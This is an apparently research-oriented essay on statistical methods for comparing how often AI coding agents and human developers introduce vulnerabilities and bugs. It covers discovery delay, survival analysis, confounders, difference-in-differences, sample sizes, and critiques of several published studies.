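Most of a vulnerability's lifetime passes before anyone knows about it. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer et al., 2025) found a median of 34 days between a CVE becoming publicly visible and a project's last commit to fix it. The study excluded cases that took more than a year, so the true figure is somewhat higher, but it is still small compared with a lifetime of several years. There are exceptions, such as the vulnerabilities studied in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026), which left a trace in a project's development more than a year before their public disclosure.

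Alexopoulos's team also found that the lifetimes closely follow an exponential distribution, except for the oldest 2% or so. A constant discovery rate would produce this pattern, with a vulnerability that is still unknown as likely to be found in its eighth year as in its first. The newer kernel data fit this fairly well. With a median lifetime of 5.4 years, a constant rate would mean that 12% of vulnerabilities were fixed within a year of being introduced, and the actual share was just under 11%.

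Ordinary bugs are found much faster than vulnerabilities, and 57% of the bugs in Qu's data were fixed within a year. A study can therefore compare agents with people sooner if it counts bugs instead of vulnerabilities.

### What the delay does to the ratio

Suppose that agents and people introduce vulnerabilities at the same rate, and that discovery runs at a constant rate with a median delay of four years. That is longer than the median in Alexopoulos's data and shorter than the one in the newer kernel data. The share of vulnerabilities found by age t, in years, is then

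share found = 1 − 2^(−t/4)

This gives the share of vulnerabilities discovered as 58% for human code that is five years old and 8% for agent code that is six months old. If the two kinds of code differ only in age, a researcher who compares discovered vulnerabilities per commit gets a ratio of 0.08 / 0.58 = 0.14, so agents appear about seven times as safe as people. Agents that were three times as risky would still appear less than half as risky.

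The result hardly depends on the assumed median. The ratio would be 0.22 with Chromium's median of 1.6 years and 0.12 with tcpdump's 8.9 years. As discovery gets slower, the ratio approaches the ratio of the two ages, which is 0.1 here.

Restricting the study to recent commits helps but doesn't remove the problem. If a study covers one year of commits and agent use grows during that year, the agents' commits will be younger on average. If the agents' commits were three months old on average and people's were six, the ratio would still be only about 0.5.

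In Qu's data, kernel bugs introduced in 2010 took 9.9 years to find on average, and those introduced in 2022 took 0.8 years. This drop can easily look like progress because, as Qu points out, a bug from 2022 can't yet have gone unfound for ten years. Qu prefers to compare the share found within a year, which rose from 0% to 69%.

That comparison has the same flaw, because the share is a percentage of the bugs found so far. With a constant discovery rate and a four-year median, the share would have doubled from about 17% to 35% without any improvement. The 0% is probably misleading too, because Linux developers have regularly named the commit that introduced a bug only since about 2013. A bug introduced in 2010 and fixed in 2011 would rarely be in the data.

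### Comparing code of the same age

The simplest remedy is to give every commit the same follow-up window. The researcher counts only vulnerabilities found within, say, six months of the merge, leaves out commits less than six months old, and divides by the number of remaining commits. In the example above, the count would then include 8% of each group's vulnerabilities, and the ratio would be 1.

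Counting only vulnerabilities discovered within six months leaves very few to compare. If 0.11% of commits introduce a vulnerability, as in Iannone's data, 100,000 commits would introduce about 110, of which about nine would be discovered in that time. With nine each for AI agents and human developers, the 95% interval for the ratio of their rates would run from 0.4 to 2.5.

A short window also captures only the vulnerabilities that people find quickly. In Li and Paxson's data, the median lifetime was 230 days for SQL injection and 781 days for buffer overflows. If agents introduced more SQL injections and people more buffer overflows, agents would look worse at six months than after ten years. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant differences in lifetime between types within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. They concluded that the gap came from differences between the projects in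 which each type occurred, so it should matter much less within a single project.

### Survival analysis

Survival analysis, which comes from medical research, uses every commit for as long as the researcher can observe it. A commit with no known vulnerability when the study ends is censored: the researcher knows only that nobody had found one by that age. The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of commits still without a known vulnerability at each age:

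S(t) = product of (1 − d / n) over all ages up to t at which someone found a vulnerability

In this formula, d is the number of commits in which people found a vulnerability at that age, and n is the number still under observation just before that age. Suppose agents made 10,000 commits. At three months, 8,000 are still under observation because the others are younger, and people find vulnerabilities in four of them. At nine months, 3,000 are still under observation, and people find vulnerabilities in three.

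S(9 months) = (1 − 4/8,000) × (1 − 3/3,000) = 0.9985

So about 0.15% of commits have a known vulnerability by the age of nine months. Dividing seven by 10,000 would have given 0.07%, less than half as much.

Researchers usually compare two groups by reporting a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which people find vulnerabilities, at a given age, in commits that had none known until then. The usual method is a Cox model, which compares agent and human commits of the same age each time someone finds a vulnerability. It can limit the comparison to commits in the same project. The model assumes the ratio stays the same as the code ages.

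Handling censoring properly can change the conclusions. For example, *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026) found that lines with more content last longer, an effect that an ordinary regression on lifespan did not detect.

But survival analysis corrects only for unequal time. For young code, the hazard ratio is approximately

hazard ratio = (ratio of introduction rates) × (ratio of discovery speeds)

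The data can't separate how often code contains flaws from how quickly people find them. If people find flaws in agent code half as fast as in human code, agents will appear half as risky as they are, however large the sample. A hazard ratio therefore measures risk only if people search both kinds of code equally hard.

### How long agent code survives unchanged

*Will It Survive?* (2026) applied these methods to a different event, the next change to a line of code. Rahman and Shihab followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories, from the merge until 31 December 2025. The last pull requests date from 1 August, so they could follow every line for at least five months. They compared agent lines only with human lines in the same repository.

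By the end, developers had changed 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93), so agent lines were less likely to change. This result gives every pull request the same weight. When every line counted equally, a few huge pull requests dominated the result, and the ratio was 0.91 (interval 0.69 to 1.20).

An earlier version of the paper reported 0.84, with an interval of 0.83 to 0.85. The revision accounts for lines from one pull request tending to change together, and its interval is about nine times as wide. An analysis of vulnerabilities would need the same adjustment if one pull request introduces several.

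Even when time was measured from the merge, the groups weren't fully comparable, because the typical pull request from Copilot, Codex, Cursor or Claude Code was merged in June 2025 and the typical human one in April. The hazard ratio for these four agents was 0.76, but it was 0.96 when Rahman and Shihab compared only lines merged in the same repository and month. That second estimate is imprecise (0.74 to 1.24) because few repositories had both kinds of pull request in the same month.

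None of this shows that the agents' code is more secure. The vulnerable line in XStream stayed unchanged for four years because nobody had noticed the problem. Lines also change for reasons unrelated to security, such as when someone renames a variable. Bug fixes made up only a slightly larger share of the commits that later changed agent code (35.6%) than of those that changed human code (32.5%). But the researchers could follow lines from the four agents for at most 281 days. With a median delay of four years, people would have found only about an eighth of the vulnerabilities by then.

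### Unequal search

Search effort varies widely even within one project. In Qu's kernel data, the average bug lasted 1.1 years in BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, and 4.2 years in the drivers for CAN bus, a network used in cars. Qu suggests that fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash, covers BPF much better. A follow-up post by Pebblebed, the venture fund that published Qu's analysis, reports that 117 "super-reviewers" catch kernel bugs almost twice as fast as everyone else. If agents write more of the code in well-tested areas, people will find the flaws in agents' code sooner.

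The differences between projects are larger. Most of the 682 projects in Li and Paxson's data had a single recorded vulnerability, while Linux had more than 900. Li and Paxson warn that researchers choose what to investigate, so raw counts are a poor guide to how secure software is. Their data also exclude projects without a CVE. Many small projects built with agents will never get an advisory, because nobody outside the project examines them. Only about 2% of the repositories in AIDev are in its subset with more than 100 stars.

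Comparing code of the same age does not correct for differences in how hard people search for vulnerabilities. If agents and human developers were equally risky and all the code were one year old, but people searched a quarter as hard in the projects where agents work, they would have found 16% of the human vulnerabilities and 4% of the agents', for an agent-to-human ratio of 0.27.

Even after someone publishes an advisory for a vulnerability, researchers may be unable to find the commit that fixed it. Alexopoulos's team searched hard for fix commits and found them for only 5,914 of 11,959 CVEs. The share was 85% for FFmpeg and 34% for Linux. Li and Paxson, who relied on links in the database, tied 3,094 of 80,741 CVEs to a fix in Git, although the 80,741 include CVEs in closed-source software. Developers also fix some vulnerabilities without mentioning the CVE or requesting one.

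Comparing agent and human code within one project, and preferably within one part of it, reduces both problems, but it doesn't help if nobody is looking for vulnerabilities in that project. In that case, researchers have to look for them by examining equal-sized random samples of agent and human code with the same tools and for the same amount of time.

### AI tools that find vulnerabilities

AI tools have begun to shorten the delay. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, said in March 2026 that AI-made reports to open-source projects had suddenly become good, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026). With one simple prompt, he got a tool to list 60 problems in the kernel and a fix for each. About two thirds of the fixes were right, and the rest still pointed to fairly real problems. Many of the bugs were simple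 mistakes in error handling, and he didn't say how many were vulnerabilities.

A large search of this kind can suddenly change the ratio. The table uses the earlier example, in which agents and people are equally risky, and adds a single search that finds half of the remaining unknown vulnerabilities.

| What the AI tools search | Found in human code (5 years old) | Found in agent code (6 months old) | Naive ratio |
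|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 8% | 0.14 |
| Both | 79% | 54% | 0.69 |
| Human code only | 79% | 8% | 0.11 |
| Agent code only | 58% | 54% | 0.93 |

If the tools search everything, known vulnerabilities rise by about a third in human code and more than sixfold in agent code. Anyone who follows only a count of AI-linked vulnerabilities, such as Vibe Security Radar's, could mistake this increase for a sudden decline in the quality of agents' code. If the tools concentrate on old, widely used software such as the kernel, agents will look even safer than before.

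The effect may also be more irregular than a single jump. Alexopoulos's team expected the spread of fuzzing after 2016 to raise the average age of fixed vulnerabilities at first, as old ones were found, and then to lower it. They saw neither change in Linux. Fuzzing kept finding very old flaws years later as people improved the tools, and many of the bugs it found never got a CVE.

AI tools that search for vulnerabilities also make equal follow-up windows misleading if the windows fall in different years. Suppose a researcher follows human commits from 2020 and agent commits from 2026 for six months each, and AI tools have cut the median delay before discovery from four years to one between those dates. Six months would then be enough time to find 8% of the vulnerabilities in the human commits and 29% of those in the agent commits. Agents would appear to introduce vulnerabilities 3.5 times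 as often as humans even if the true rates were the same.

The commits therefore need to match in calendar time as well as age. Researchers can compare agent and human commits that were merged into the same project in the same month, and follow both to the same date. New tools then affect both groups, though not necessarily equally, since a project might run an AI reviewer only on pull requests from agents. If the reviewer stops vulnerabilities before the merge, the lower agent count reflects a real gain in security. But any vulnerabilities it finds after the merge raise the agent count only because the agents' code got an extra check.

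## How to build a fair comparison

Matching agent and human commits by month and tracking them for the same length of time removes most of the bias from late discovery. The researcher still has to choose a denominator for the vulnerability rate, check that the agents and humans did similar work, and collect enough data.

### Choosing the exposure

In a hypothetical example, two teams of the same size work for one year, one writing all its code with agents and the other by hand.

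| | Agent team | Human team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | 20,000 | 10,000 | |
| Lines added | 1,200,000 | 200,000 | |
| Tasks completed | 12,000 | 5,000 | |
| Vulnerabilities introduced | 120 | 40 | |
| Per 1,000 commits | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Per 10,000 lines | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Per 1,000 tasks | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Per month | 10 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The same 160 vulnerabilities make the agents look twice as safe per line and three times as dangerous per month.

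A rate per commit tells a reviewer how risky the next commit is likely to be, but it falls if a team splits the same work into more commits. A rate per line shows how careful the code is line for line, and it flatters whoever writes more lines than necessary. A maintainer deciding who should do a piece of work needs the rate per task, which requires a record of tasks, such as the project's issues. The monthly figure shows the total harm:

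vulnerabilities per month = vulnerabilities per task × tasks per month

If the agent team had matched the human rate of 8 per 1,000 tasks, it would still have introduced 96 vulnerabilities, 2.4 times as many as the human team, because it completed 2.4 times as many tasks. Real increases in output vary. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) estimated that projects with no sign of already using an AI code editor made 36% more commits and added 77% more lines after adopting agents, while projects that already used one hardly sped up.

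Agents' changes are often larger than people's, so counting vulnerabilities per commit or per line can change the result. Robbes and colleagues found that the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines, compared with 11 for the median human commit. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found security smells in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 4.6% of human ones, but the difference per line was negligible. The median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for the human ones.

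A few very large changes can also dominate a rate per line. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) measured how soon developers modify merged code. Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 with every line weighted equally and 1.19 with every pull request weighted equally, though neither differed significantly from 1. One pull request of 36,537 lines, which developers hardly touched afterwards, made up 41.7% of Devin's lines.

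Researchers should exclude generated files and bundled third-party code from the line count. In the same dataset, bundled code made up about a third of the lines in human pull requests but very few of the lines in agents' pull requests. Including it would have understated the human vulnerability rate per line by about a third.

### Differences other than the author

Comparing agent and human commits within the same repository controls for differences between projects. In Rahman and colleagues' data, developers modified 51.7% of Devin's pull requests within 30 days and 46.0% of human ones. In the 31 repositories that had both, developers modified a smaller share of Devin's pull requests than of human ones. This method excludes projects with only agent or only human code, so its results may not apply to them.

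Comparing commits from the same months matters for human code too, because people's habits change. In the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, the median human commit grew from 16 changed lines in 2020–21 to 21 in 2025–26.

Comparisons should also stay within one type of task. Keywords in commit messages identify the type poorly. Rahman and colleagues found that keyword rules agreed with human labels at 0.38 and language models at about 0.7, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two bug fixes may still differ in difficulty, and Kraishan suggests that people may give agents small, well-specified tasks.

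Before looking at where the vulnerabilities are, the researcher should also mark which files handle logins, permissions, payments or untrusted input. Otherwise, the known flaws may influence which files count as sensitive. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) adjusts for whether a file contains source code, tests, documentation or something else. That removes some of the difference, but it treats a login page and a colour picker alike because both are source code.

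Programming language matters because some weaknesses, such as buffer overflows, are common in C and rare in Python. Comparing agent and human code within the same project usually controls for language. In projects that mix languages, the researcher should also match on the language of the changed files.

Review is harder to account for because its strictness can depend on who wrote the code. If maintainers check agents' pull requests more strictly, fewer of the agents' flaws reach users. A study of the risk to users should therefore count vulnerabilities after the merge and not adjust for the amount of review. A study of what agents and people write should examine pull requests as first submitted, including those that maintainers later rejected. Maintainers reject agents' pull requests more often than people's, so the agents' merged pull requests are probably better than their average submission.

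To control for developer skill, the best comparison is between the same person's commits with and without an agent. If too few people work both ways, researchers can match developers by how many commits they had already made to the project. But agents may let beginners submit code they couldn't have written themselves, and holding skill fixed narrows the question by leaving out any vulnerabilities that result.

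The researcher should record the agent and model version and report results for each separately, because a pooled result changes whenever the mix of agents in the data changes. swatiahuja also kept near-autonomous agents apart from agents that a developer steers.

### The dispute over commit size

Researchers disagree about whether to compare only changes of similar size. In the earlier example, agents' changes are three times as large as people's, say 60 lines against 20, but equally risky per line. An agent's change is then about three times as likely to introduce a vulnerability as a person's, but a comparison adjusted for size shows no difference.

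If the agents' tasks needed 60 lines, the figure adjusted for change size is the right one, because a person would also have had to write 60 lines and would have run the same risk. This is swatiahuja's reason for adjusting. Without the adjustment, the analysis mostly measures who makes the bigger changes.

Suppose agents' commits average 60 lines and humans' average 20, with the same number of vulnerabilities per line. The agents' commits then contain three times as many vulnerabilities, but adjusting for lines of code reduces that ratio to 1. If both sides got the same tasks and 20 lines would have been enough, the right ratio is 3, because the adjustment hides the harm from the extra lines. If the agents got tasks that needed 60 lines, the right ratio is 1. The commit history would look the same in both cases, so no statistical test on commit sizes can show which ratio is right.

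Some adjustments for size are easy to overlook. Xia and Miller say they want to estimate the total effect of authorship, and they don't list size as a confounder. But their model of scanner findings treats the number of changed lines as exposure, so it compares rates per line. If agents write more lines than necessary, the findings that result from the extra lines don't raise the agents' rate.

The best solution is to adjust for task size as estimated before any code was written, for example by the maintainers. If no estimate exists, the researcher should report the ratio both with and without adjusting for size. If the two results are close, whether to adjust hardly matters for that dataset. If they differ widely, the researcher should examine a sample of tasks to see how much of the agents' code was necessary.

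### A regression model

With several confounders, exact matches soon run out. Logistic regression adjusts for all of them at once:

```
log(p / (1 − p)) = a[project] + b × agent + c[month]
                   + d[task type] + e × sensitive + f[language]
```

Here p is the probability that a commit introduces a vulnerability, and the left side is the log of the odds. The term a[project] gives each project its own baseline, so agents don't look worse just because they work on projects that are risky for everyone. The variable "agent" is 1 for an agent commit and 0 for a human one. Its coefficient b measures the difference between agents and people on otherwise similar commits, and e^b is the odds ratio. If b is 0.405, the odds ratio is 1.5, which is nearly the same as the rate ratio because vulnerabilities are rare.

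The other terms likewise adjust for the month, the type of task, whether the commit touches sensitive files, and the language. To report agents separately, the researcher replaces b × agent with one coefficient for each agent.

A project where nobody has found a vulnerability can't affect b, because its baseline already accounts for the zeros. A large dataset may therefore contain little information about b. An ordinary fit with hundreds of baselines and only a few vulnerabilities in each project also tends to exaggerate b. Conditional logistic regression avoids this exaggeration by comparing commits only with others from the same project.

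For their scanner findings, Xia and Miller instead assume that the projects' baselines follow a bell curve. This keeps all the projects in the analysis, but it requires assuming that a project's baseline risk is unrelated to how much it uses agents.

The model's usual standard errors treat every commit as independent, but commits from one project share reviewers, old code and security researchers. A single audit may reveal ten flaws, or agents may do unusually badly in one project because it gives them poor instructions. Clustering the standard errors by project accounts for this by basing the uncertainty on how much the result varies between projects. The baselines don't account for this dependence because they only capture each project's average risk.

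Clustering the data by repository can change the conclusion. In Rahman and colleagues' line-by-line comparison of Devin with people, the 95% interval for the hazard ratio was 0.88 to 0.91 when they treated lines as independent and 0.43 to 1.89 when they clustered by repository. They also ran 22 versions of the comparison across repositories, with different but defensible choices. Developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code in 15 versions without clustering but in only three with it, about as many as when the researchers shuffled the author labels at random.

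Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are only a few dozen projects. In that case, the researcher can use a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of whole projects and recalculates the ratio each time.

### Difference-in-differences

Researchers can also study what happens to a whole project when it adopts agents. A before-and-after comparison isn't enough, because attackers, tools and the project itself change over time. Difference-in-differences therefore subtracts the change in similar projects that did not adopt agents:

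effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

If adopters went from introducing 2.0 vulnerabilities a month to 3.0, and non-adopters from 2.0 to 2.4, the estimated effect would be 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 a month. This estimate covers total harm, including the effects of extra output and any change in how people write and review code. The researcher needs the date of adoption but doesn't have to label each commit.

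The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without agents the adopters would have changed by the same amount as the others. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) tried to make this assumption plausible by matching similar projects. They found 806 projects that had added a configuration file for Cursor, an AI code editor, and treated the date of that file as the adoption date. They compared these projects with 1,380 that never added one but had the same main programming language and similar activity before that date, including in each of the last six months.

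Projects adopt agents at different times. This is a problem for the standard regression, which partly compares later adopters with early adopters that agents have already affected. He et al. instead fitted a model only to months without Cursor, used it to predict what each adopter would have done without Cursor, and subtracted that prediction from what happened.

Researchers can't test the parallel trends assumption directly, but they can check whether an "effect" appears before adoption. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) reports a test with a fake adoption date three months early, which found no effect, as expected if trends were parallel. Agarwal and colleagues did see some differences before adoption. In projects that already used AI editors, code complexity was higher two months before the first agent pull request, so agents can't have caused all of the later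 gap.

Projects that have used agents from the start have no earlier period to compare against, so they have to be left out or studied separately. They may be common. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* reports that 19 of 28 sampled projects using the agent OpenHands had adopted it within 30 days of being created. New projects built mostly by agents could be riskier than older projects that adopt agents later, but difference-in-differences can't show this.

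Developers in the comparison projects may use AI tools that leave no trace. He et al. therefore describe their result as the effect of Cursor compared with current practice, not with writing code by hand.

Vulnerabilities are also rare on a monthly scale. If 0.11% of commits introduce one, a project with 100 commits a month gets about one every nine months. Both teams counted scanner warnings instead. A study that counts vulnerabilities needs many more projects. It also has to date each vulnerability by when it entered the code, because those found just after adoption will often be years old.

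### How many commits a study needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For groups of equal size, the number of commits needed on each side is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the human and agent rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. If people introduce a vulnerability in 0.5% of commits and agents in 0.75%, the study needs about 15,600 commits a side. With rates of 0.1% and 0.15%, it needs about 78,000.

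Both studies would contain about 195 commits that introduce vulnerabilities, so the researcher can plan around the number of vulnerabilities. Only known vulnerabilities count towards that number. The earlier example, with a human rate of 0.11% and six months of follow-up, had about nine known vulnerabilities per 100,000 human commits. At that rate, detecting a 1.5-fold difference would take roughly 870,000 commits from each group.

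Extra human commits can partly make up for a shortage of agent commits. With ten human commits for every agent commit, the first study would need about 10,000 agent commits instead of 15,600.

Clustering raises all these numbers. The standard correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the average number of commits per project on each side, and ρ measures how much more alike two commits from one project are than two from different projects. With 200 commits per project and a ρ of 0.005 (an invented value), the sample doubles to about 31,000 a side at the 0.5% rate and 156,000 at the 0.1% rate. Comparing within projects reduces the penalty, because a risky project then raises both rates. What remains is the variation between projects in the gap between agents and people.

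Adding projects helps more than adding commits from the same projects. Rahman and colleagues had 87,634 lines of Devin's code, but only 31 repositories with both Devin and human code. Within those repositories, they could reliably detect only hazard ratios below 0.32 or above 3.13. A study that finds no difference should report which hazard ratios it could reliably detect, so that readers don't take the result as proof of equal risk.

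### A protocol for an observational study

A study along these lines could follow merged pull requests in a few hundred projects for a year.

1. Before collecting any data, the researchers publish their question and analysis plan. The question could be how many times as likely one agent's pull requests are to introduce a confirmed vulnerability as people's, on the same kind of task. The plan fixes the exposure, the exclusions and the treatment of size. Researchers can still run other reasonable versions, as Rahman and colleagues did, but they report all of them.

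2. The projects log who wrote each commit when it is made. The log records the agent, the model version and whether a person edited the code. Developers who work without AI confirm that too, so that a missing signature doesn't decide who counts as human.

3. For each agent pull request, the researchers pick up to three human ones from the same project and month, with the same type of task and the same sensitivity. They match only on things settled before anyone wrote the code. They also limit how many pull requests come from any one project, as Kraishan did for the human ones.

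4. Every pull request gets the same follow-up time, and the researchers search all of them with the same tools and for the same number of hours.

5. Two security experts confirm each suspected vulnerability without knowing who wrote the code. They see no names, signatures or commit messages. A standard formatter can remove some of the remaining style. Afterwards, the experts guess the author of each change. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed.

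6. The results give a separate ratio for each agent and model version, with an interval clustered by project and the number of projects behind it.

Searching the pull requests for vulnerabilities takes the most time. At one hour each, 15,600 pull requests from agents and 15,600 from humans would take about 16 person-years. Researchers could save time by searching sensitive code first, where they should find more vulnerabilities per hour.

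### Assigning tasks at random

Even this study can't rule out that maintainers give agents easier tasks in ways the logs don't capture. A randomised trial would address this. Maintainers would list tasks that either an agent or a person could do, and a computer would assign each one at random, separately for each project and type of task. The code would then go through normal review, and the same blinded experts would check it.

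Difficulty, sensitivity and necessary size would then be equal on average, so the dispute over adjusting for size would mostly disappear. If an agent writes three times as much code for the same task, any extra vulnerabilities count against it. The researchers should group tasks by whether they were originally assigned to an agent or a human, even if a person later takes over from a failing agent. Otherwise, the agents' hardest tasks would be counted as human work.

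Trials on real work are possible. Becker and colleagues ran controlled experiments in which experienced open-source developers did everyday tasks with AI tools (cited in He et al.), though these measured speed. Measuring vulnerabilities would need a far larger trial. If 50 projects each assigned 20 tasks a month, reaching 15,600 tasks in each group would take about two and a half years, and the agents would be out of date by then. Restricting the trial to code where people introduce vulnerabilities in 5% of tasks would reduce this to about 1,470 tasks in each group, or three months. FFmpeg's rate of 5.8% per commit suggests that such code exists, but the trial's result would apply only to similar code.

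Maintainers would also have to let sensitive tasks be assigned at random to agents or people, and volunteers would have to give up choosing their own tasks. Many would probably refuse, or keep the most critical tasks out of the trial. Developers who know experts will check their code may take more care than usual, which would make human code look safer than it normally is.

A smaller trial could run inside the observational study, using the same projects and experts. With a few hundred tasks, it would be too small to compare vulnerabilities precisely, but it could measure the amount of code that agents and people write for the same task. The researchers could then use that measurement to decide how far to adjust for code size in the larger dataset.

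## Evidence from bugs and vulnerabilities traced to agent commits

Three studies have traced bugs to agent and human commits, and in all three the agents did about as well as people or better. The studies counted bugs, not vulnerabilities. Vibe Security Radar traces vulnerabilities to agents but has no comparable count for human commits.

| Study | Measure | Agents | Result (below 1 favours agents) |
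|---|---|---|---|
| swatiahuja | Odds that a commit introduced a bug, adjusted for size and repository | Human-driven agents | 0.57 (0.42 to 0.76) |
| The same | The same | Bot agents | 0.75 (0.43 to 0.95) |
| *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* | Agents' share of the commits just before human bug fixes, divided by their share of all commits | Claude Code | 0.33 |
| The same | The same | OpenHands | 0.38 |
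| The same | The same | Aider | 0.56 |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Share of merged pull requests that introduced a bug | Five agents together | Lower for agents in all four periods, significantly so in one |

### 112,382 commits in 28 repositories

swatiahuja covers roughly the first year in which projects merged agents' pull requests. The team labelled commits with a detector that reads eight kinds of trace, including bot accounts, co-author lines and branch names. Six reviewers then checked 124 commits without seeing the labels, which put the detector's precision at 96.2%. Its one real weakness was a person adding a follow-up commit to an agent's pull request.

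The team sorted agent commits into three groups. Bot agents, such as Devin and Copilot's coding agent, work with almost no supervision. Human-driven agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, are steered by a developer and made most of the agent commits. The remaining commits carry a co-author line and little other evidence of AI. All three groups were at or below the human level.

These are odds ratios, so they overstate the difference in rates if bugs are common. If SZZ traced bugs to 20% of human commits, an odds ratio of 0.57 would mean it traced bugs to 12.5% of comparable agent commits, a rate ratio of 0.62.

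The interval for bot agents, 0.43 to 0.95, is lopsided. Logistic regression normally gives an interval centred on the estimate on a log scale, which would put the estimate at 0.64, not 0.75. Resampling a small number of repositories could produce this mismatch, as could a typing error. Either way, the bot result is less reliable than the one for human-driven agents, whose interval is centred as expected.

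A bigger concern is the rule in some versions of SZZ that shields fix commits, and so favours agents. The post says that a finding which disappears without the rule isn't real. The fix rates in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* give an idea of how much it could matter. In projects that use Claude Code, 55.4% of its commits and 41.8% of human ones had bug-fix keywords. If fixes are as likely as other commits to introduce bugs, the rule would turn a true ratio of 1 into

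(1 − 0.554) / (1 − 0.418) = 0.77

If the 0.57 figure comes from a version with the rule, and the 28 repositories have a similar mix of work, the corrected figure would be about 0.74, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.99. Agents would still look safer, but the difference would be barely statistically significant.

The commits' ages could matter even more. The listed controls cover lines added, lines deleted, files touched and the repository, but not how long people had to find the bugs. Agent use grew during the year, so the agents' commits are probably younger. If they were four months old on average and the human ones eight, then with the median delay of 0.7 years that Qu found for kernel bugs, people would have found 28% of the agents' bugs and 48% of the human ones. Even if both groups introduced bugs at the same rate, the ratio would then be 0.58, almost exactly the reported result.

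False blame has the opposite effect, pulling any ratio towards 1. The true ratio could therefore be well below 0.57 or somewhat above 1. Repeating the analysis with the same follow-up time for every commit would narrow this range considerably.

### The commit before a human bug fix

Khosravani and Mockus used a much larger dataset and a much rougher method. They looked only at who had made the previous commit to a file that a person later fixed. They calculated the ratios from more than 60 million bug fixes and read the low values as evidence that agents do not introduce more defects than people.

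But the measure can give ratios this low even when agents and people introduce bugs at the same rate. One reason is that it leaves out fixes by agents. Suppose that agents make 10% of commits and introduce 100 of a project's 1,000 bugs. Developers often ask an agent to repair its own work, so suppose also that agents fix 60 of those 100 bugs, but only 90 of the 900 that people introduced. People then fix the remaining 40 agent bugs and 810 human ones. Agents introduced 4.7% of the bugs that people fix but made 10% of commits, so the ratio is 0.47 when it should be 1.

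Timing is another problem. Consider a project with 8,000 human commits before it adopted an agent, followed by 1,000 agent commits and 1,000 human ones, so that the agent made 10% of all commits. If people fix bugs at a steady rate, only one in nine human fixes comes after the adoption date, and the other eight can't follow an agent's commit. Even if half of the later fixes do, they are only 5.6% of all human fixes, and dividing that by the agent's 10% share of commits gives a ratio of 0.56. Many of the later fixes will also be to files that nobody has touched since before the agent arrived. If half of them are, the ratio drops to 0.28.

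So agents just as careful as people could have a ratio between 0.28 and 0.56 in such a project, and all three reported ratios fall in that range. This assumes the fixes came from the projects' whole histories, which seems likely given that there were 60 million. Counting only fixes and commits made after the adoption date would remove part of the problem, but it would still include fixes to files that nobody had changed between that date and the fix.

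Committing in small pieces can also lower an agent's ratio. If an agent splits its work on one file into ten small commits, all ten count towards its share of commits, but at most one can be the last commit before the next human fix.

Khosravani and Mockus compared their shortcut with ordinary line-by-line blame on 357 pairs of human fixes and files, and the two methods agreed on whether an agent or a person was responsible in 99% of cases. But the shortcut attributed only 2.0% of the pairs (about seven) to agents, and line-by-line blame only 1.1% (about four), so labeling every pair "human" would have agreed with line-by-line blame just as often. The comparison also doesn't test the effect of the missing agent fixes or the timing, because both methods started from the same human fixes.

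The dataset is also missing between 15% and 46% of the most recent commits, so the previous commit on record is often not the actual previous commit. Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios their weakest evidence on quality and want to measure them again on complete histories.

Their figures for reverts are probably more reliable, because they compare agent and human commits from the same projects and periods.

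| Agent | Agent commits later reverted | Human commits later reverted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |

Developers revert commits for many reasons, including a broken build or a change of plan, but a vulnerability that nobody has noticed won't lead to a revert.

The share of commits that fix bugs also rose in 18 of 20 projects after they adopted Claude Code, by a median of 9.9 percentage points. Khosravani and Mockus think developers give these agents a lot of repair work, which fits the high share of fixes among the agents' own commits. But a project with more bugs would also need more fixes, and these figures can't distinguish the two explanations.

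### Merged pull requests from Python projects

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did by far the best job of matching agent and human code by age. They divided the time between each repository's first and last agent pull request into four equal periods and drew equal numbers of merged agent and human pull requests from each period, for a total of 2,275 of each kind. The agent and human code therefore comes from the same projects and has had roughly the same time for its bugs to surface.

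A smaller share of the agents' pull requests introduced a bug in every period.

| Period of agent use | p-value | Effect size (Cramér's V) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.560 | 0.015 |
| Second | 0.110 | 0.060 |
| Third | 0.175 | 0.041 |
| Fourth | 0.021 | 0.068 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if agents and people were the same. Only the last period's p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues conclude that the differences are mostly not significant and negligible in size.

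That conclusion probably understates the result. Splitting the sample four ways leaves each test with roughly 350 to 750 pull requests per group. The gaps all point in the same direction, and combining the four tests with Stouffer's method, weighted by sample size, gives a p-value of about 0.005. However, the tests treat every pull request as independent. If similarities among pull requests from the same project halved the effective sample size, the combined p-value would be about 0.05.

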